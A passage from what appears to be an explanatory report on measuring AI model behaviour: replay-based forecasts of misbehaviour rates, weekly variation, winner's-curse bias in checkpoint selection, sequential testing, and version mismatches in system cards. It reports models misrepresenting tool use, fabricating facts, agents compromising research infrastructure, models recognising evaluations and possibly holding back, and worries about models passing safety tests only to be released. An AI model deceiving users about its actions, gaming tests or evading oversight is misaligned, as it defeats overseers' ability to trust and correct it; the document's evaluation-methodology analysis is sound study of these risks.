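−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

and lower is better. For GPT-5.4, the replay scored better than the previous model's rate on 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on average (p = 0.66). If neither method had an advantage, a result at least this favourable to the replay would turn up about two times in three.

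A few common behaviours largely determined that average. The replay's success with lying about tools almost exactly cancelled its failure with fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remainder. The replay did much better on behaviours whose rates changed more, which is where it was most needed. It came closer than the old rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. When a rate changes little, the old rate is already close, and the replay adds errors of its own.

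The published result is less favourable to the replay than the frozen one. After seeing the outcomes, the team found that it had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the rival forecast look worse than it was. Correcting the rival forecast's inputs raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66. Another correction strengthened the rate estimates from Challenging Prompts. The replay still beat those estimates in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but the team doesn't count this as confirmation because it made the correction after seeing the results.

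#### The calculator error

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team's automated audit would have found it before that release. For GPT-5.4, however, the method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but 35.2 occurred. A developer relying on the forecast would have expected the rate to fall by more than four fifths, but it tripled.

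### Separating changed traffic from a faulty replay

A forecast can miss because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues compared three rates for GPT-5.4:

- the rate in real use;
- the rate when GPT-5.4 replays its own users' conversations;
- the rate when GPT-5.4 replays conversations from GPT-5.2's users, which is the forecast.

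The real rate and the replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations involve the same model and traffic, so a difference between them comes from the replay environment. Replaying older conversations instead changes only the traffic, so a difference between the two replays comes from that change. Suppose the real rate is 30, the replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 15, and the replay of older conversations gives 20. The environment halves the rate, and the older traffic then raises it by a third. Because the two errors partly cancel, the forecast of 20 is too low by a factor of only 1.5.

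In the study, the largest errors came mainly from the environment. The team estimates that with a perfect replay, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. It suspects the main problem was that it generated the replies with different software from the kind that serves ChatGPT, and it has since fixed this.

That estimate assumes that changed traffic matters as much in real use as in the replay. If GPT-5.4's users asked for more work that goes wrong only with live tools, neither replay would show those failures, and the split would count them as an effect of the environment instead of the traffic. So the 2.5 may be too low, particularly for behaviours that involve tools.

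Tool responses are difficult to replay because web pages and files change, and letting an untested model act on live systems would be unsafe. For coding agents, the team had another model imitate the tools' responses, giving it the original session and a copy of the code from that time. When a third model was asked to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model worked without these aids, the third model chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time.

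#### Conversations from the wrong years

Sheahan and Carroll used much older data to predict how often recent models misbehaved. Their source was WildChat, a public collection of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT data, which is a modest loss of accuracy for a gap of two to three years.

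The average obscures much larger errors for behaviours closely tied to the way agents work. For the six such behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll tracked, including lying about tools and calculator hacking, errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. The age of the WildChat conversations explains only part of this, since users also volunteered them in exchange for free access, and about two thirds of those sampled had no more than two user messages. Still, a developer can probably reuse old conversations to forecast ordinary chat failures but needs recent ones for agents.

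### Variation between weeks of the same release

Williams and colleagues also compared the weekly rates within each release. They dropped any week with less than half the median weekly sample, because a rate from a small sample can vary widely by chance. They also left out GPT-5.4, whose data covered only about two weeks.

For the median behaviour, the rate varied more within a single release than between one release and the next. A team could therefore mistake an ordinary difference between weeks for an effect of the new model. Above the 75th percentile the pattern reversed, so the largest changes tended to come with a new model.

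Not all of the variation within a release comes from users. OpenAI changed system prompts and made other adjustments while the models were in use, and the data can't separate the effects of those changes from the effects of changes in traffic. Rates also vary by chance, even when weeks with few conversations are excluded. The study had about 200,000 GPT-5.1 conversations from four weeks, or 50,000 a week if spread evenly. At that volume, a behaviour with a constant rate of 10 per 100,000 would occur about five times a week on average. By chance alone, about one week in eight would have two or fewer cases, and about one in eight would have eight or more.

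The data for each release also came from a different time of year. The GPT-5 data ran for 97 days from early August, the GPT-5.2 data covered Christmas and all of January, and the GPT-5.4 data ran from March 12 to 26. The team therefore forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour during a school term partly from GPT-5.2 conversations held over the holidays.

The team had chosen long windows because they cover more kinds of conversation and average out seasonal swings. After seeing the weekly figures, the team suggested that the most recent traffic might have worked better. This is plausible for a launch a few days away, but a developer forecasting a whole year would still need to know how much the seasons matter.

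### What OpenAI warned about GPT-5.5

OpenAI used the same method in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) and warned that the estimates reflect one point in time, while traffic and the company's measuring software both drift. Replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations did not reproduce the rates from that model's real use, so OpenAI also acknowledged that its estimates were sometimes significantly biased.

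One estimate was that about 56 in every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies might break the harassment policy before other safeguards took effect. For GPT-5.4, the harassment forecast was too low by a factor of 1.7. An error of up to that size in either direction would put GPT-5.5's true rate anywhere from 32 to 97 per 100,000. Compared with GPT-5.4's 63, that could be a large improvement or a serious decline. The replay also showed more fabricated facts than before, but OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false alarms, possibly more for one model than the other.

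OpenAI had GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 continue the same set of internal coding-agent sessions, so differences in traffic can't explain a difference between the models. GPT-5.5 behaved slightly worse in several categories, almost entirely because of minor misconduct. This is stronger evidence about which model behaves better than about how often either will misbehave outside the company, where people set different tasks.

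### One usage trend, several growth rates

Capability and adoption figures also depend on the period measured. OpenAI has published figures for its researchers' daily use of coding agents, valued at its list prices for customers.

| Period | Median researcher | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | $162 | |
| Mid-August | more than $600 | more than $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
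| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

The July figure comes from Finance.ua's *OpenAI розкрила, скільки її дослідники витрачають на ШІ-агентів для програмування*, the August figures from OpenAI's September report, the September figures from TechRadar and the October figures from OpenAI's November report.

The growth rate depends heavily on the starting date. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, described OpenAI's chart as flat at about $150 to $165 from June into July. Someone who looked only at those weeks would have concluded that growth had stopped. From July to October, the median grew almost fifteenfold, doubling about every 23 days. From mid-August to October, it doubled about once a month. From September to October, it rose by 62%, a rate at which it would double in about six weeks.

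*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, by Epoch AI's Emberson, fits trends whose growth rate can change at certain dates. This is better than drawing one line through a flat stretch and a steep one, but the monthly doubling describes only the recent stretch.

OpenAI also concluded in its November report that the gap between the heaviest users and the rest was widening. That was true from September to October, when the 90th percentile rose from about 7 times the median to almost 10 times. But it had been nearly 12 times the median in mid-August, so the relative gap had narrowed since the summer, although the gap in dollars grew throughout. All these dollar figures would also rise if researchers switched to a model with a higher list price without giving it more work.

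#### Workdays and calendar days

The part-month problem takes another form in OpenAI's figures for how long its agents run. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every workday of human labour. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per calendar day for October.

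Adjusted for weekends, agent use per researcher has grown by a factor of about 2.6 since August. Comparing the two figures directly gives a rise of only 84%, because the newer one is an average over calendar days. At 5.7 workdays per calendar day, agents put in about 40 workdays a week for each researcher, or about eight for each day that a researcher with a five-day week works. The estimate is approximate because OpenAI may have counted researchers and their hours differently in the two reports.

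#### Weeks under restriction

A period of a few weeks can be unusual, as OpenAI's training in the summer of 2026 shows. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it under tighter restrictions. Computing for reinforcement learning dropped sharply, and the two-week pause described earlier was in the same period. Until August 6, most of the reinforcement learning on Astra-class models was done to test the new safety and security measures.

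A rate of unwanted actions measured in those weeks would mostly reflect test runs in a hardened environment, so a developer who used it to predict ordinary training could be badly wrong. Conditions were still not normal in mid-August, when Help Net Security reported that many workloads were waiting for OpenAI to upgrade their environments.

On August 7, OpenAI placed further restrictions on Astra. Over the next week, the share of computing that a reader looked at would have decided what they saw:

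- Computing for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%.
- Computing for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the Astra decline.
- The total barely changed. These percentages imply that it fell by only about 2%, and that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of it beforehand.

Someone watching only the total would have missed the restrictions, while someone watching only Astra might have thought research had slowed dramatically. A comparison starting in early July would have shown a large fall in the total, because that window includes the shutdown.

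### Choosing a fairer window

#### Match the dates and the stage of release

The windows used to compare two models should be the same length, have the same mix of weekdays, and start the same number of days after release. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4 from day 7 to day 21, which leaves out the first week, when many people are likely to be trying out a new model. Windows matched this way can still fall at different times of year, as they would if one model came out in August and the other in December.

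The cleanest solution is to run both models over the same weeks and randomly assign users to them. If the new model is not yet public, the developer can replay the same conversations with both models, as OpenAI did with its coding agents. Where neither is possible, the fixed-mix calculation above corrects only for differences the team has measured.

#### Set a minimum number of events

A minimum number of sessions, such as the 50 that OpenAI required for its research-task success rates, does little to make estimates of rare behaviours reliable. Dropping weeks with under half the usual sample doesn't guarantee enough events either, since the usual sample may be too small. The relative standard error of a rare behaviour's rate is about 1/√K, where K is the number of events. A team that wants a relative standard error of 20% therefore needs about 25 events, which would take about 250,000 replies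 if the behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000.

If a week has too little data, the team should combine it with neighbouring weeks instead of dropping it. The shortage may have a cause, such as a holiday or an outage, and leaving such weeks out makes the release look more uniform than it was.

#### Include the variation between weeks

The usual margin of error treats every reply as an independent draw from the same conditions. Suppose a model produces 100,000 replies a week for four weeks, with weekly failure counts of 20, 35, 28 and 45. The average is 32 per 100,000. Pooling all 400,000 replies and their 128 failures into one sample gives a standard error of 2.8 and a 95% interval of about 26 to 38.

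Treating each week as one observation gives a more realistic interval. The weekly rates have a standard deviation of 10.6, so the standard error of their average is 10.6/√4, or 5.3. With only four weeks, the 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors on each side of the average, from about 15 to 49. It is three times as wide as the first interval, and grading more conversations from the same four weeks would hardly narrow it.

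With two weeks of data, the multiplier rises from 3.18 to 12.7, which makes the interval almost useless. A team with only two weeks can estimate week-to-week variation from earlier releases if the product and its users have stayed broadly similar. Even a well-calculated interval applies only to weeks like the ones in the sample, so if the developer gives the model a new tool in week five, the team should start a new window.

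## Does testing many times and keeping the best result bias the score?

Yes, because a test score reflects luck as well as ability, and the checkpoint with the highest score has usually benefited more from luck than the others. If a team reports the score it used to choose that checkpoint, the figure will on average be too high, even if the test is fair and all the results have arrived. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Reinforcement learning makes this bias more likely because scores can lag behind the model, which leads teams to test often.

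### How large the bias is

Suppose ten checkpoints each answer 500 questions, and each would get 50% right in the long run. The standard error of one checkpoint's score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 0.0224, or about 2.2 points

If the ten errors are independent and roughly normal, the largest will on average be 1.54 standard errors above zero. The best score therefore averages about 53.4%, which overstates the checkpoint's accuracy by 3.4 points. For K equally good checkpoints,

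average bias = c(K) × standard error

where c(K) is the average of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. The last three columns of the table give the bias in percentage points at 50% accuracy.

| Checkpoints | c(K) | 36 questions | 500 questions | 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 8.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 12.8 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
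| 100 | 2.51 | 20.9 | 5.6 | 2.8 |

The bias depends more on the number of questions than on the number of checkpoints. Testing 100 checkpoints instead of 10 raises the bias by less than two thirds, while using four times as many questions halves it.

#### Shared questions and real differences

Checkpoints usually answer the same questions, which reduces the bias. If the test happens to contain easy questions, every checkpoint's score rises, so none gains an advantage. Only the errors that differ between checkpoints affect the choice. If the errors of every pair of checkpoints have correlation ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 would cut the 3.4-point bias to 1.7 points.

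Real differences reduce it further, because the winner then owes part of its lead to skill. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive a formula that covers both effects. If s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true abilities and e is the part of the standard error that differs between them,

average bias = c(K) × e² / √(s² + e²)

With ten checkpoints and s and e both equal to 2.24 points, the bias is 2.4 points. The chosen checkpoint is also really 2.4 points better than the average one, so choosing it was worthwhile even though its score is too high.

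*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the bias on SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks. The top two of 173 systems each scored 79.2%, which the paper estimates was 0.9 points too high. The bias would have been nearly 5 points if the systems had been equally able and their errors independent, but they differed in ability and were tested on the same tasks. Even a 0.9-point bias matters, because 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that.

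Their correction needs only a record of which system solved which task, so a developer could apply it to checkpoints too. For SWE-bench Verified, it works like this:

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and rank all the systems on that sample.
2. Record how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on all 500 tasks.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the excess.
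4. Multiply the average by √(268/500), because the smaller samples are noisier than the full test, and subtract the result from the published score.

The correction uses samples smaller than the full test because full-size resampling is unreliable when systems are nearly tied. Xu and colleagues tested it on 14 benchmarks by ranking systems on half the tasks and checking the winners on the other half. It reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73, but it can overcorrect when the real gaps between systems are about as large as the noise.

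#### The bias measured on checkpoints

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this bias in 75 training runs, each with 10 to 31 checkpoints. They repeatedly split the test questions in half and chose the checkpoint that did best on one half. The chosen checkpoint beat the run's last checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 on the other, so almost all of the apparent gain was luck.

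A team could have kept the last checkpoint in these runs and lost very little. That may not be true of reinforcement learning, where a model can get much worse late in training, as Verma's search agent did.

### What happened when Verma used a larger test

Verma at first chose that agent's checkpoints using about 36 questions from each dataset. The checkpoint from step 750 scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions, but only 55.6% and 35.0% when tested on 500 questions from each. Some neighbouring checkpoints also changed places in the ranking.

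With 36 questions, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about ±16.3 points, so either fall could be chance even without selection. But selection makes such falls likely. By the formula above, the best of four equally good checkpoints would score 8.6 points too high on average. The size of the falls is also uncertain because even Verma's two 500-question evaluations gave this version different averages, although it was the best of its family in both.

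Verma now uses 500 questions to choose a checkpoint, which gives a margin of ±4.4 points, and considers this enough to detect a 5-point gap. But that margin applies to a single score. The margin for the gap between two independent scores is ±6.2 points, so a 5-point lead could still be chance. Testing both checkpoints on the same questions reduces the margin here too. If only one of the two is right on a fifth of the questions, the margin for the gap falls to about ±3.9 points.

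### Reusing the same questions

The bias can grow when a team keeps judging changes with the same small test. Hu and Tang studied this with Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round the model proposed four rewrites, and the software kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. A team that tunes its training settings against one test set does something similar.

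With a set of 16 questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on that set than on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Much of the bias arose early. With 16 questions, changes accepted in the first round looked 9.1 points better on average than they were.

Accepting only apparent improvements adds to the bias when most changes are harmful. A change that makes the model worse by one standard error will still look like an improvement 16% of the time, and in those cases the measured gain averages about half a standard error.

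Testing the starting version and the current version on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, because 64 questions is a small sample.

### When the highest score is the cautious choice

Anthropic counts the best dangerous-capability score from any Claude Opus 4.6 snapshot, and it samples each snapshot several times on agentic tests. The winner's curse affects these scores too, but overestimating a dangerous capability leads to more protection.

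Suppose a company requires stronger safeguards if a model scores above 50% on a 500-question test of hacking knowledge, and it tests ten snapshots that each have a true score of 48%. Each snapshot has about an 18% chance of exceeding 50% by luck, but if their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. The company would probably add the safeguards even though every snapshot's true score is below the threshold.

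Keeping the best result may still be acceptable, because a test can understate a skill by much more than this selection overstates it. In one of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research skills, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) as with the standard one. If the standard scaffold kept a skill from showing in all of ten snapshots, taking their highest score would not reveal it.

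The same habit would be misleading for safety failures. Suppose ten snapshots each break a rule on 5% of prompts, and the developer tests each on a separate set of 300. The lowest measured rate will average about 3.2%, so publishing it would make the failure rate look over a third lower than it is. The cautious equivalent is to publish the highest failure rate, or to test the release candidate again on new prompts.

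Anthropic doesn't appear to have done this for Opus 4.6, since it generally reported other results from the final model. But a developer that doesn't choose among published figures can still get a similar effect if it keeps changing the model until the failure rate looks acceptable.

### Training until the safety tests pass

Nostalgebraist suspected that this procedure was behind the Claude 4 system card. According to nostalgebraist, it could let through at least two kinds of unsafe model, one that recognises tests and behaves well in order to be released, and one that has learned to behave well in the specific situations tested but not in similar ones. The released version might also be the first snapshot to pass by luck, with the same tendencies as earlier ones.

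A hypothetical example shows how much testing snapshots until one passes could weaken the evidence from a pass. Suppose a sound model passes a set of tests 95% of the time and a flawed one passes 20% of the time. If the two were equally likely beforehand, a single pass raises the probability that the model is sound to 83%. Suppose instead that the developer tests up to six snapshots and releases the first that passes. If training never repairs the flaw and each result is independent, at least one of six flawed snapshots would pass 74% of the time. At least one of six sound snapshots would almost always pass, so a pass raises the probability that the model is sound to only 58%.

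The calculation assumes that nothing improves between tests. If the developer finds and removes the cause of a failure, a later pass is much better evidence. So the dispute is largely about whether training removed the underlying tendency or only the behaviour that the tests could detect.

Anthropic employees who worked on the assessment disputed the description of their process. They said that most of the work was searching for new inputs that would make the model misbehave, so there was no fixed list of tests to train against. For some behaviours, including blackmail, they had avoided training on examples that resembled the test. They also tracked which tests had influenced training and gave more weight to the others. They argued that a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some point in its development, and they had examined both early and late snapshots.

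This last argument is the best reply, because a record of many snapshots can show a behaviour disappearing gradually, which a single pass cannot. If that happens on tests that never influenced training, luck is an unlikely explanation. But the employees conceded part of the criticism. One agreed that continuing until the best search finds nothing raises a similar problem, and another said they had not kept any test unused until the end. They also said the assessment was never meant to prove the model safe, and that the case for release rested mainly on the model's limited capabilities.

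#### What independent tests could settle

An outside evaluator with its own unpublished tests could check whether good behaviour extends beyond the cases the developer used. If the released model passed the developer's tests but failed similar new ones, that would be strong evidence that the developer's result came from luck or a narrow fix. A pass on the outside tests would be stronger evidence of good behaviour than a pass on the developer's, because the developer did not use the outside tests to choose the model.

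Apollo Research examined an early snapshot of Claude 4 for sabotage. *notes on claude 4 system card* argues that a second outside assessment would have added nearly as much as the first, because the first could have missed things too. That seems right if the second evaluator uses different methods, since repeating the same tests would mostly miss the same things.

Using an independent evaluator doesn't help if the model can tell it is being tested. Anthropic left full results from three families of extreme scenarios, such as blackmail, out of its Claude Haiku 4.5 system card. According to its explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model often said it was being evaluated, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to represent what it would do in real situations. An outside evaluator using equally artificial scenarios would have the same difficulty.

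### Looking at results before they are all in

A team can also get a false result with a single new model if it checks the score repeatedly as answers arrive. Suppose a new checkpoint is no better or worse than the old one, and the team compares them after 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 questions, declaring a difference whenever the result is significant at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. This is lower than the 23% for five separate experiments because each comparison includes the data from earlier ones.

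#### Limits for planned looks

A group-sequential design sets stricter limits at each look to keep the total false-alarm rate at 5%. The table shows how many standard errors from zero a difference must be for the team to stop.

| Questions so far | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 200 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 300 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 400 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
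| 500 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.04 |
| Total false-alarm rate | 14% | 5% | 5% |

The Pocock limits make it easier to stop early than the O'Brien–Fleming limits, which require very strong evidence at first but are only slightly stricter than an ordinary test by the last look. The O'Brien–Fleming limits suit a team that wants to announce an improvement, since it rarely needs to do so after 100 questions. A team checking for serious harm may reasonably pause on weaker evidence and accept more false alarms, because a needless pause usually does less damage than a missed danger.

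#### Tests that allow a look at any time

Group-sequential limits depend on a schedule of checks, but an always-valid test lets the team check the results after every question and stop at any time. PACE, which Hu and Tang describe, does this with imaginary bets. The test starts with one unit of money and ignores questions that the old and new versions both get right or both get wrong. On each remaining question, it bets half its money that the new version is right.

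A win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the versions are equally good, the bet is fair, so the expected amount stays at one. The chance that a fair game turns one unit into 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long it lasts. The team can therefore accept the new version when the money reaches 20, for example after eight wins in a row, and keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

Betting half the money each time tends to grow it only if the new version wins more than about 63% of the questions on which the two versions differ. The test will usually miss smaller improvements, though betting less each time would help.

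An always-valid interval uses the same idea to give a range for the score that holds at every look, but it is wider than an ordinary interval. For 500 questions at 50% accuracy, one common version gives about ±6.8 points even when tuned for that sample size, compared with ±4.4 for a single planned look.

Hu and Tang point out that these guarantees no longer hold if developers first choose the best of several candidates or reuse the questions in later rounds. None of the stricter acceptance rules they tried, including one that confirmed each winner on a second set of questions, produced better final models than accepting the candidate with the best score.

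#### Stopping early exaggerates the effect

Even with a correct false-alarm rate, a result that stops a test early is usually too large. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 55% and the team is checking whether it exceeds 50%. After 100 questions the standard error is 5 points, so the Pocock limit requires a score of at least 62%. Every positive result at this look therefore overstates the 5-point improvement by at least 7 points.

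Medical trials show the same pattern. Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, compared 91 trials stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that studied the same questions but were not stopped early. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If the full-length trials found a 20% reduction in risk, the stopped trials would typically find a 43% reduction. The comparison may exaggerate the bias somewhat, because the trials that ran to the end include those with unlucky early results. The gap was largest in trials with few events, and many tests of rare AI failures also have few events.

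### Choose on one test, report on another

The simplest remedy is to choose the checkpoint with one set of questions and report its score on a different set, which the team uses only once. Luck may have raised the chosen checkpoint's score on the first set, but that luck doesn't carry over to the second.

Tian, Tang and Wu (2026), in *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit*, used separate examples to choose and evaluate a checkpoint of a model that writes drawing programs to reproduce images. They split 1,095 examples into Dev-150, for choosing the checkpoint and studying its behaviour, and Final-945, for the final evaluation. The checkpoint they chose, checkpoint 100, wrote programs that produced an image on the first try 92.7% of the time on Final-945. The margin of error with 945 examples is about ±1.7 points, whereas with 150 it would be about ±4.2.

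Putting most of the examples in the final set made that figure precise but left fewer for choosing a checkpoint. This probably matters little when checkpoints are similar. In the runs that Chang and colleagues studied, increasing the selection set from 32 to about 310 mathematics examples improved the chosen checkpoint's accuracy on new questions by only 0.32 points.

The final test should also differ from the training reward. *PragReST* (2026), a method for teaching models to understand implied meaning, saves a checkpoint at every reinforcement learning step and chooses among them using newly generated questions. The same automatic judge scores the answers and supplies the training reward, so a checkpoint that had learned to exploit the judge could be chosen. The final results come from separate benchmarks, which could reveal the problem.

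Using a score to choose a checkpoint after training is also different from using it to decide when to stop. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on image and tabular data. When every checkpoint was available, choosing by the measure that mattered, such as accuracy, usually worked at least as well as choosing by loss. When that measure also determined when to stop, training could end before better checkpoints appeared.

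A team with too few questions for two useful sets can split them many times. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, start with a fixed shortlist of candidates and use only questions that played no part in producing it. In each split, one part of the questions sets each candidate's weight, and the other part supplies the scores. The average over all the splits estimates how well this way of choosing performs on new questions, which can differ from any one candidate's score.

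A final test works only while it stays out of development. If the release candidate fails and the team uses the result to repair the model, those questions become part of the selection process, as nostalgebraist also noted, and the team needs a new final test for the repaired version. It can prepare by sealing several sets of questions in advance, though these smaller sets will give less precise scores. With 300 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ±5.7 points.

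## Which version and date do published safety results describe?

Even a sealed final test's results apply only to the version tested. Developers often publish results from several versions of a model under one name, and they keep changing both the model and the document after release. To use a published figure, a reader needs to know which checkpoint was tested, which safeguards were on and when the test took place.

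### OpenAI's o1 and its near-final checkpoint

In December 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. On several tests of dangerous capabilities, it looked no better than o1-preview, the version OpenAI had released that September. OpenAI (2024) reported in its system card that o1 solved 46% of hacking exercises at high-school level, 13% at college level and 13% at professional level, compared with 50%, 25% and 16% for o1-preview.

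Zvi Mowshowitz's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon, who said the company had run these tests on an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well than the released model. Another user asked why OpenAI hadn't tested the current version and revised the card. Roon answered that progress was so fast that the company had to write more of these cards, and that the tests were meant to certify that models weren't dangerous, not to show off their abilities. Mowshowitz objected that the card was supposed to establish before release whether the model was dangerous, and that testing a weaker version defeated this purpose.

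The second part of Roon's answer doesn't help OpenAI. If a weak checkpoint crosses a danger threshold, the stronger release probably does too, but the release may also cross a threshold that the checkpoint stays below. A low score from the checkpoint therefore can't show that the model people will use is also below the threshold.

Mowshowitz's criticism also went too far in places. OpenAI did disclose that the dangerous-capability tests used "a near-final, post-mitigation model", though only in one sentence that didn't explain how that model differed from the release. Mowshowitz inferred that the refusal tests had also used a different checkpoint, but neither the card nor Roon's posts establish this. Mowshowitz also assumed that METR had tested the final o1, but OpenAI had written that METR tested an earlier checkpoint.

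There was another mismatch, which Mowshowitz didn't mention. OpenAI reported that an automatic monitor had flagged 0.17% of o1's responses as deceptive, but according to the same passage, the monitor had read about 100,000 responses from o1-preview.

### When an older result can stand in for a new one

Eight weeks later, OpenAI (2025) was more precise about which versions of o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, it had tested. Outside testers attacked a near-final checkpoint, and two studies with human participants measured that checkpoint's persuasiveness. All the other tests used the launched model. OpenAI carried the older results over because the two versions shared a base model and differed only by small improvements in post-training.

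That is a sensible reason for keeping the result of a test that takes people weeks to repeat. It is more convincing for tests of knowledge than for tests of refusals, since a little post-training can change refusals a great deal. A developer could support it by running a quick automatic test of the same property on both versions.

Suppose a near-final checkpoint scored 30% on an expensive hacking test, and the policy requires stronger safeguards at 50%. The developer gives both versions 300 automatic hacking tasks. The released version alone solves 6% of them and the older version alone solves 4%, so the released version is 2 points better. The standard error of that difference is

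√((0.06 + 0.04 − 0.02²) / 300) = 0.018, or 1.8 points

The true gain on the automatic tasks could therefore be as large as about 5.6 points. If gains on the two tests are broadly similar, the old result of 30% still supports the decision. If the near-final checkpoint scored 46% instead, the developer should repeat the expensive test.

The automatic test has to measure the right property. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, tested several configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra that used the same underlying checkpoint with different safeguards. Four of them scored between about 59% and 62% on a test of virology knowledge, but their refusal rates differed widely. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early configuration refused 2.1% of requests for help evading DNA order screening, while an updated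 one refused all of them. A developer could have reused the knowledge score from one configuration for the next, but not the refusal rate.

### One model with several sets of safeguards

SecureBio's work shows how quickly a result can go out of date. SecureBio received access on October 26, reported the low refusal rate of 2.1% on October 30 and got the updated configurations on November 6. It delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. The 2.1% figure was accurate for about a week, and it apparently led OpenAI to fix the problem. It never applied to the version the public got, because every configuration with the full production safeguards refused all these requests throughout. The finding still mattered, since users may get past the filters with a jailbreak or have them switched off under a trusted-access scheme.

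The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for the same model after its release, in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated December 1. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and it warns that the results don't reflect public use. RBC-Ukraine's *GPT-6 Astra прошла самый сложный кибертест британского правительства* reports that the fastest successful attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes. It also reports OpenAI's response that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the company applied stricter safeguards at launch. Both positions can be right, because AISI measured what the model could do without those safeguards, and measuring what an ordinary customer could do would require a different test.

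OpenAI itself reports some results with and without a safeguard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in simulated workplaces, where the model could make unauthorised purchases or disclose private data. One safeguard is a policy that tells the model when to ask the user for approval. The share of tasks with a misaligned outcome was:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
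| Without the confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the policy, the default for users | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Bad outcomes became about 2.7 times rarer for users with the default settings, but someone who compared Sol without the policy to Astra with it would conclude that they had become six times rarer.

Anthropic gives such configurations separate names. It describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as one model released in two forms. Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology, while a few trusted partners can use Mythos 5 with the relevant safeguards lifted. OpenAI has begun to put dates in its labels. According to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, OpenAI specifies the November 23 version in its danger rating for the GPT-6.2 that answers ordinary chats, which distinguishes it from the Astra and Sol models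 released a week earlier. A date is more useful than a separate name if the developer expects to update the model again under the same name.

Differences between configurations may also explain some disagreements among outside testers. Mowshowitz noted that Sequitur Research found large improvements in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological skills, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. He suspected that the model had recognised some tests and held back. That is possible, and OpenAI did find more signs that this model recognises tests. But SecureBio by itself worked with six configurations, so it makes sense to check first whether both groups tested the same one.

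### o3 on FrontierMath

An unfinished version of o1 made the release look weaker than it was, but early results for o3, OpenAI's next large reasoning model, made that release look stronger. On December 20, 2024, months before the release, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI had commissioned. Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025 and measured about 10%.

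| | December 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | OpenAI | Epoch AI |
| Model | Pre-release o3 | Released o3 |
| Computing per problem | Very high | A standard high setting |
| Problems | Probably 180 | 290 |
| Score | 25.2% | About 10% |

Chance can't explain the gap. The standard errors are about 3.2 and 1.8 points, so the 15-point difference is roughly four times its standard error.

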